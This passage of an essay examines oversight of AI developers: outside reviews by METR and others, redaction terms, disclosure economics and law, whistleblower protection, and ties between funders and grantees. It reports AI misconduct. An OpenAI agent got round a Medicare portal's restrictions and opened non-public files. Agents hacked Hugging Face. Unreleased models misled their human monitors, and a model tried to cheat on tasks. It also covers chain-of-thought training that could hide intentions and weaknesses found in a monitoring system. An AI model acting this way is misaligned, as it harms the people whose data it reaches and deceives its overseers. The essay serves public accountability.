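The field's rapid change is a further difficulty. Another participant, Jason, argued that evaluation works best for established charities whose work stays much the same for years, so that a review remains valid. Giving What We Can's experience supports his argument, since neither of the two funds it recommended will have lasted much more than three years after its review.

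### What AI developers let reviewers see

Outside review of developers has grown much faster. Developers have something to gain from it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists building trust as one of the aims of such testing. Many of the reviews have been done by METR, a nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, which studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI systems.

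In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) together with METR's independent review of it. The report argues that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, was one of its four authors. As a funder, he had relied mainly on informed people he already knew to find his mistakes.

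METR's review improved Anthropic's report. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't directly shaped the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that any training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A critic who saw only the published version could not have caught the mistake.

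METR's checks had limits too. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but had done only one such interview by the time it published. It couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model, and it couldn't publish the completed list of assumptions.

Readers also have to take some of METR's changes of mind on trust. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later model, METR withdrew one objection and softened others after Anthropic privately supplied more information. METR marked where it had done this but couldn't always say why. Some of the private information counted against Anthropic. When Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems, METR published this and became slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in the others.

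Anthropic let METR comment on what it had removed from the public versions. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were fair, whether the cuts balanced commercial interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. In the later report, METR found all five cuts broadly justified but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. Readers who trust METR's judgment can use its comments to assess redactions they can't see.

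### Who controls what reviewers publish

The terms have varied from one review to the next, even at the same company.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | Time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Full report, internal documents, answers from staff | About ten weeks | Anthropic checked METR's text; METR could comment on Anthropic's redactions |
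| Four developers, early 2026 | Best internal models and private information | One month | No company approval, but any company could leave silently |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model and its raw chain of thought | Before release | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Code, documents and some staff | Three weeks | Public summary only; OpenAI could redact |
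| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Evidence on OpenAI's premises | Six days | OpenAI could redact; METR stated whether this affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Models, training data and some staff | Four months | OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not because it is unfavourable |

METR had the most freedom to publish in the second of these reviews, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no company could veto the public report, although each could withhold its own private information. But until a company approved the use of that information, it could also drop out without any announcement. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left, which is the same problem as with the blocked verdict.

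METR admitted that its need for good relations with developers had influenced the process. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. Any careful author might drop such claims, but METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, though these would have helped a job applicant choose between them.

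METR (2026) reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and said it hadn't changed any conclusions as a result of that check. It still warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

Access didn't produce a clear answer in that case either. METR tried to measure the longest software tasks the model could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. It got about 11 hours if it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusted neither figure. It relied partly on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals.

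Reviewers have seen a developer's systems most closely when working on its premises. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to a three-week review of the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the system.

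OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers had agreed to publish only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. In this case, deeper access came with tighter limits on publication, though both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

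Reviewers can have little time on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the data they got were too limited, and OpenAI invited them back twice.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for further work inside the company. Apollo's terms deal with several of the earlier problems. It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce's terms are weaker. Its first assessment lasts six weeks, and it can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

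In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of reviewers but argued that the agreements fell well short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The reviewers have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. METR's first assessment is also narrower than the one it had proposed. OpenAI said it designed the arrangements with the reviewers' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

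Developers have reason to be cautious, because a reviewer who works with several of them could carry secrets from one to another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. But colleagues who don't know about a project can't point out its mistakes. METR at first let only a small team see Anthropic's 2025 report, and widened the group later.

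### Who pays the reviewers

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, or donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It does use extensive free access to the companies' models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with the leading developers for staff because it needs people who could otherwise work there. Competing for them is expensive, and according to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

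Other research groups have different policies on paid work for AI developers. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists past projects with xAI and Anthropic, for model evaluations in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot in 2024. A paying customer can switch to another evaluator after a bad result, and METR's policy is meant to prevent that risk.

METR names a wide range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Having many donors keeps it from depending on one foundation, but does not rule out financial ties to the companies it reviews. It also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose funder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

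An anonymous newsletter essay, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, argues that METR has solved its funding problem but still depends on companies to grant access voluntarily. More donors wouldn't change that. Unless the law requires access, a developer that dislikes a review can honour the agreement and then decline to sign another.

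## The case for compulsory disclosure by AI developers

A developer that can turn reviewers away can also choose when outsiders hear about its accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The Australian government learned of it from an email in September.

### What developers knew first

OpenAI asked an AI agent to look up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When a portal refused some of its requests, the agent got round the restrictions and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

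TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the breach happened on 18 June, that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, and that OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. A duty to report incidents would have changed nothing for the first 54 days, because neither OpenAI nor the government's own systems had detected the breach. The other 30 days are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then wrote to a public mailbox instead of contacting officials directly.

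Outsiders also can't examine the strongest models. On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones and were struggling to control them. Some of these models had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

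Axios's sources were unnamed, but METR had measured part of the same gap earlier that month. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump, but internal models ruled that out. Even Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

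In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The error matters because California's AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only the developer knows for certain which of its models exceed that threshold.

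Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter in 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with the public. The signatories didn't think all the companies would share it voluntarily.

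### Why companies might disclose without a law

Economists once had a good reason to expect sellers to disclose information voluntarily. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, argued that a seller who can prove a product's quality will usually do so, because buyers will take silence as bad news.

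Suppose organisations vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, each can prove its quality for free, and everyone knows this. If they all stay silent, outsiders will assume each is average, at 0.5. Every organisation above 0.5 then gains by disclosing its quality. Those still silent now average 0.25, so every organisation above 0.25 gains by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst have nothing to gain, and outsiders have learned the quality of almost every organisation without a law requiring disclosure.

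In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Pachocki admitted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the 2024 letter, thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Within weeks, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that labs rarely share such data.

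In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had also volunteered figures on how much of its research was done by AI, how well it oversaw its agents and how it divided its computing power.

But each company chose what to publish, and a true figure can leave out a great deal. Kaplan observed that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability. The later training that made o1 so much better doesn't affect pretraining loss, so someone who had only OpenAI's chosen measure would have missed the improvement.

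### When silence pays

Grossman and Milgrom's argument fails if outsiders can't tell whether a silent organisation has anything to reveal. Ronald Dye worked out the consequences in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose again that quality varies evenly from 0 to 1, but only half of organisations have evidence they can show. The others have none, perhaps because they never ran the test, and can't prove that they have none.

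An organisation with good evidence will show it, and one with bad evidence will hide among those that have nothing to show. Call the dividing line *t*. Out of every 100 organisations, 50 have no evidence, and their average quality is 0.5. Another 50*t* have evidence but hide it, because their quality is below *t*. Their average is *t*/2. The average quality of everyone who stays silent is therefore:

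(50 × 0.5 + 50*t* × *t*/2) ÷ (50 + 50*t*) = (1 + *t*²) ÷ (2 + 2*t*)

Outsiders who reason correctly will value a silent organisation at this average. An organisation exactly at the threshold *t* does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so the average must equal *t*. That gives *t*² + 2*t* = 1, so *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

About 71 of the 100 organisations stay silent, and 21 of those are withholding evidence. Outsiders value a silent organisation at 0.41, which benefits one with a quality of 0.1 at the expense of good organisations that have no evidence to show. Similarly, outsiders cannot distinguish an AI developer that never tested whether its model would deceive its monitors from one that ran the test and withheld a bad result.

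The model also suggests that a law can help without forcing anyone to publish results. If 90 per cent of organisations have evidence, the line falls from 0.41 to 0.24 and only 32 of the 100 stay silent. Requiring developers to run certain tests, and to say publicly that they have run them, would make it much harder to hide a bad result.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Robert Verrecchia, 1983) shows that organisations may also stay quiet because publishing would harm them, even when everyone knows they have the evidence. Suppose that publishing leaves an organisation worse off by 0.1 because competitors learn from it. An organisation of quality *t* gets *t* − 0.1 if it speaks and *t*/2 if it doesn't, so organisations below 0.2 say nothing. Pachocki's worry about competitors concerns this kind of harm.

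Both models assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more when the guess was high. Players usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. After a silence, guessers tended to guess too high, as the players who hid low numbers expected. Guessers became more sceptical of silence when the experimenters told them the true number after each round.

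Cinema audiences seem to make the same mistake. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) that films that studios had withheld from critics earned more at the US box office than similar films that critics had seen.

The public gets little of the feedback that improved participants' guesses in the laboratory. People learn what a developer was hiding only after an accident, a leak or a lawsuit, and often not even then. So a developer with something to hide probably gains more from silence than Dye's calculation suggests.

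### Scores for openness

The best record of what developers publish voluntarily is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover how a company builds a model, the model itself and what happens once people use it. Nine, for example, concern computing and its environmental effects.

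The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies published least about their training data, their computing, and how people use their models and with what effect. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It then fell partly because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added several companies, including xAI, which pulled the average down. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

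Companies can influence their scores. For the first edition, the researchers scored public information and let each company rebut its results before publication. Later they asked companies to report on themselves. For the 2025 edition, they gathered the information on six companies, including Anthropic, themselves, then let companies clarify their practices and disclose more. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged most with the researchers scored considerably higher. A low score may therefore mean that a company put little effort into the process. A company can also score high without having safe models.

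Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain nothing from a very good one. If so, an index can push the lowest-ranked companies to publish a little more, but it won't get the leading developers to publish what outsiders most need to know.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act and, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has passed a similar law. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes disclosure duties, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

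| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Similar | Normally over 10²⁵ operations, for the safety duties |
| Public documents | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Similar | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Documents for officials | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Similar | Framework, model reports, incident reports |
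| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Redactions | Allowed for trade secrets and security, with reasons | Similar | Officials see the full framework; public summaries can omit sensitive details |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
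| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. A company that redacts these documents must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

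Developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries aren't public, but they inform at least one government office about models that nobody outside the company can use. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the Act as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The state lets companies design their own precautions, makes them publish their reasons, and gives officials some power to check.

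SB 53 missed the incidents that have worried people most. It requires reports of "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control over a model generally counts only if it kills or injures someone, which an agent doesn't do by reading government files. The Act also didn't cover OpenAI's July hack of Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the Act, called the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 26 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But the report would have gone to the Californian government, which the Act doesn't require to tell the Australian government.

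The computing threshold leaves another gap. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was why the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. The company expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors', because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

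The American fines are also tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so it took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. If its revenue stayed at the second-quarter rate for a year, the highest European fine would be about $1.4 billion. A company deciding whether to publish an embarrassing result would therefore have good financial reasons to obey the European rules but few to obey California's, unless it feared the publicity.

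### Enforcement so far

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported this as a possible breach of SB 53 in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Midas could make the complaint by comparing OpenAI's promises with what the company had published, without needing secret documents.

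California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further, mostly using older powers. He opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents that SB 53 would not require it to publish, but investigators must first know what to ask for.

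In November Bonta sued OpenAI. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of testing models without proper safeguards even though it knew they were dangerous, and that the case relies on a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had already called the hack a "warning shot" and promised stricter controls on its agents.

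These disclosure laws have not yet been seriously tested. New York can't enforce its law until January, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August.

Securities law better illustrates what compulsory disclosure can achieve. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it had to tell investors that serving customers accounted for less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. The 2025 index had found that computing was one of the subjects AI companies were most secretive about.

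The filing also mentioned that Anthropic had delayed training a new model by more than a month, five weeks before its chief executive publicly announced a delay. Tech Trenches' sceptical *Same Song, New Ticker* complained that no outsider could check the dates, but still accepted that Anthropic had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An Anthropic blog post would have been weaker evidence. Prospectus rules exist to protect investors, though, so they make companies disclose what a model costs more readily than what it might do.

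### Bills before Congress

No federal law requires comparable safety disclosures from AI developers. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. A White House task force has since told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

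*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, the version introduced in July was largely a national version of the California and New York laws, with public frameworks, model reports, incident reports and redactions. It would have stopped states from adding their own requirements, but the bill's sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

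The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most to reduce the information gap between developers and everyone else. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, so officials could examine unreleased models directly instead of reading company summaries. It is also the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then developers may have replaced their current models several times.

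A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, with fines of up to $2 million a day. Two members of Congress introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, but it might not have covered that hack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The hack began in a test of an unreleased model, and the Medicare breach also began in an internal test.

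Democrats will control Congress from January, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Paperwork costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This would be a strong objection to a rule based on computing alone, but SB 53 also uses revenue as a criterion, and Anthropic proposed the lower threshold only for large developers. Sacks put leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, but four days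 later Kaplan revealed that most of Anthropic's recent models had used less than a tenth of that. The lack of disclosure had therefore affected the argument about cost as well.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem. Details of computing budgets and training methods help competitors, and McCandlish accepted that publishing its figures would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. But much of that disadvantage comes from being the only company to publish. If every developer has to publish the same facts, each loses some secrets but learns its competitors' secrets in return. OpenAI opposed California's previous AI safety bill in 2024, yet by August 2026 it wanted a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Such a rule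 might have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the Medicare breach. Companies outside the law's reach would still learn others' secrets without disclosing their own, which is a reason to leave technical methods out of the public documents.

Disclosing some facts could also help people build dangerous systems faster. McCandlish used this argument to defend Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as conceding that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but arguing that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap". The redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. A law can reduce this conflict by requiring developers to give officials the full text and the public a shorter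 version, as California and the EU partly do. The public then has to trust the officials, who need enough expertise to understand the full text and enough security to protect it.

Disclosure can also become a formality. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own published framework, so a cautious company would promise as little as possible. Midas could accuse OpenAI of a breach only because OpenAI had made a specific promise. According to the Carnegie report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. If the state sets minimum contents, a vague framework will no longer protect a company, but regulators will have to revise the requirements as the technology changes. A rule requiring disclosure of only pretraining loss, for example, would have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

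Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that people mostly ignore the documents that disclosure laws produce. Few job applicants will read a 100-page safety framework, but critics like Omega or Midas will, and they can tell applicants which promises the company has broken. Disclosure by developers doesn't need many readers if a few are competent and willing to publish.

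### Protection for whistleblowers

Compulsory disclosure works only if companies disclose honestly, and often only their employees can tell whether they do. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, using paperwork that put their shares at risk. After reporters revealed this in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and released most former staff from the agreements. The open letter that followed in June asked companies to drop such agreements, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

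The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law wouldn't help them, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal. SB 53 partly fixes this by protecting certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and tell them each month what has happened to their report.

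The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have to rely on older laws. It applies to reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

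The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of both parties proposed in 2025, would extend similar protection across the United States, including to contractors. Anthropic's draft federal law would instead leave such protection to the states. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, presented this as a limit on how much state law the draft would override. Without a federal law, a whistleblower's protection will depend on where they work.

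After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees who had raised the alarm. SB 53 wouldn't protect those employees for talking to Axios. It would protect them for taking the same fears to the attorney general only if they held a job the law covers and had reasonable grounds to believe in a specific danger. A general fear that the next model will be too powerful to control might not be specific enough.

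## Does closeness make a funder better informed or more biased?

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 apply to AI developers, not to the foundations that fund safety research. A foundation doesn't have to tell the public why it chose one group over another, or whether its staff are friends with the people they fund, as they often are in a field as small as AI safety.

Insiders think this closeness is useful. Someone who has shared an office with a researcher knows how that person reacts when an experiment fails, which a funder can't learn from an application. Karnofsky's case for relying on a network of informed people depends partly on such knowledge. Critics accept that friends know more, but think they also find it harder to say no. An outsider who hears about a grant can't tell whether the grantmaker was relying on private knowledge or doing a friend a favour.

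Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* favors allowing some personal connections between grantmakers and grantees. Many of the organization's grantmakers had strong connections in their fields, and Open Philanthropy believed it would miss some of its best opportunities if it ruled out every grant with a personal connection.

### Open Philanthropy and Redwood Research

Omega's 2023 critique of Redwood Research listed Redwood's ties to Open Philanthropy, its main funder. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's four-member board. Another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. Two of Redwood's leaders had, or had once had, relationships with a different grantmaker. Many Open Philanthropy staff also worked in Constellation, the office Redwood ran, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

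Omega suggested that poorly controlled conflicts of interest might partly explain why Redwood, a young organisation, had received so much money, but it didn't claim to know that these ties had decided the grants. Open Philanthropy made its first large grant when Redwood had little to show beyond its founders' reputation.

Omega also thought the ties gave Redwood less reason to publish. Its main funder already knew its plans and current thinking, so Redwood didn't need papers to win the next grant. If Omega was right, this closeness left other donors less informed.

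One commenter defended the board seat, arguing that funders often sit on the boards of organisations they support and that people criticised FTX's investors after its collapse for not having done so. A board member can question managers and see how they spend the money, which helps with hidden action. But a board member also shares responsibility for the organisation's success, and so may not be the best person to judge whether it deserves another $10 million.

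The same question came up in the comments on *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023), a guide to handling conflicts of interest. One reader had stopped thinking that a board seat was a good reason for a grantmaker to step aside, after hearing that such seats were normal elsewhere. Another agreed that a funder could deliberately put an employee on a grantee's board, but saw a difference if a charity applied to a fund for the first time and one of its board members happened to work at the fund. Open Philanthropy's public pages on Redwood don't explain how Open Philanthropy's chief executive came to join Redwood's board. In any case, this defence doesn't extend to the personal relationships, which give a funder no formal oversight power.

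Another commenter argued that the grants to Redwood hadn't taken money from anyone else, because Open Philanthropy had more than it could find uses for. Steinhardt replied that its grantmakers' time was scarce. He guessed that Redwood had taken up much more of that time than most grantees, given the board relationship, so it was fair to compare Redwood with the grants Open Philanthropy had never made. He was glad Redwood existed, but blamed a bias against academia for Open Philanthropy's failure to fund some excellent academics. He thought the main problem was that Open Philanthropy undervalued other researchers, but that it should perhaps also have been more critical of the last million dollars it gave Redwood.

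The grantmaker who had been slow to contact those academics attributed the delay partly to a heavy workload. The grantmaker said that contacting them had probably also been a lower priority because of a disagreement with Steinhardt about how reliably academic culture arrives at the truth and how much academics had contributed to alignment. So a funder can neglect outsiders without doing anyone a favour, because it hears more from people close to it and tends to share their opinions about which work matters. A policy on friends and relatives won't correct that.

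### What the public record shows

Open Philanthropy made grants to Redwood worth $25.4 million in 2021, 2022 and 2023, including $5.3 million in 2023. Its pages on these grants are all brief, and none mentions any of the ties.

This silence about Redwood fits Open Philanthropy's general practice, so it isn't a sign that there was something special to hide. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees and removed most of its older disclosures, saying that some of them had intruded unnecessarily on people's privacy. Grantmakers still had to tell the colleagues who approved their grants about these relationships.

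A page published a few months before the change shows what the public lost. In it, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it was giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and visit roughly once a week, and the case for the grant depended on the influence this role would bring. The page listed questions for judging later whether the partnership had worked. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers couldn't tell whether these ties had affected the decision, but they could decide how much to discount the stated reasons.

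The public can find out how much money Redwood received and what it published, and Omega has supplied the list of ties. Outsiders can't tell whether the people with ties took part in the decisions, or whether an independent colleague checked the case. The answers are presumably in Open Philanthropy's internal files.

Redwood's later success doesn't settle these questions either. According to Semafor, Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025, and OpenAI chose it as one of two main outside groups to analyse the Hugging Face hack. Berger said Coefficient's early bets on AI had "aged really well". OpenAI's choice is better evidence of Redwood's quality than another grant from the same funder. But a grantmaker can back a good project because of a friendship, and we can't infer from one success how often friendships lead to bad grants, or what the unfunded academics would have done with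 the money.

### Evidence from science funding

Economists have measured the effects of closeness in medical research, where committees of scientists review grant applications. Danielle Li studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work, which suggests that they study similar things.

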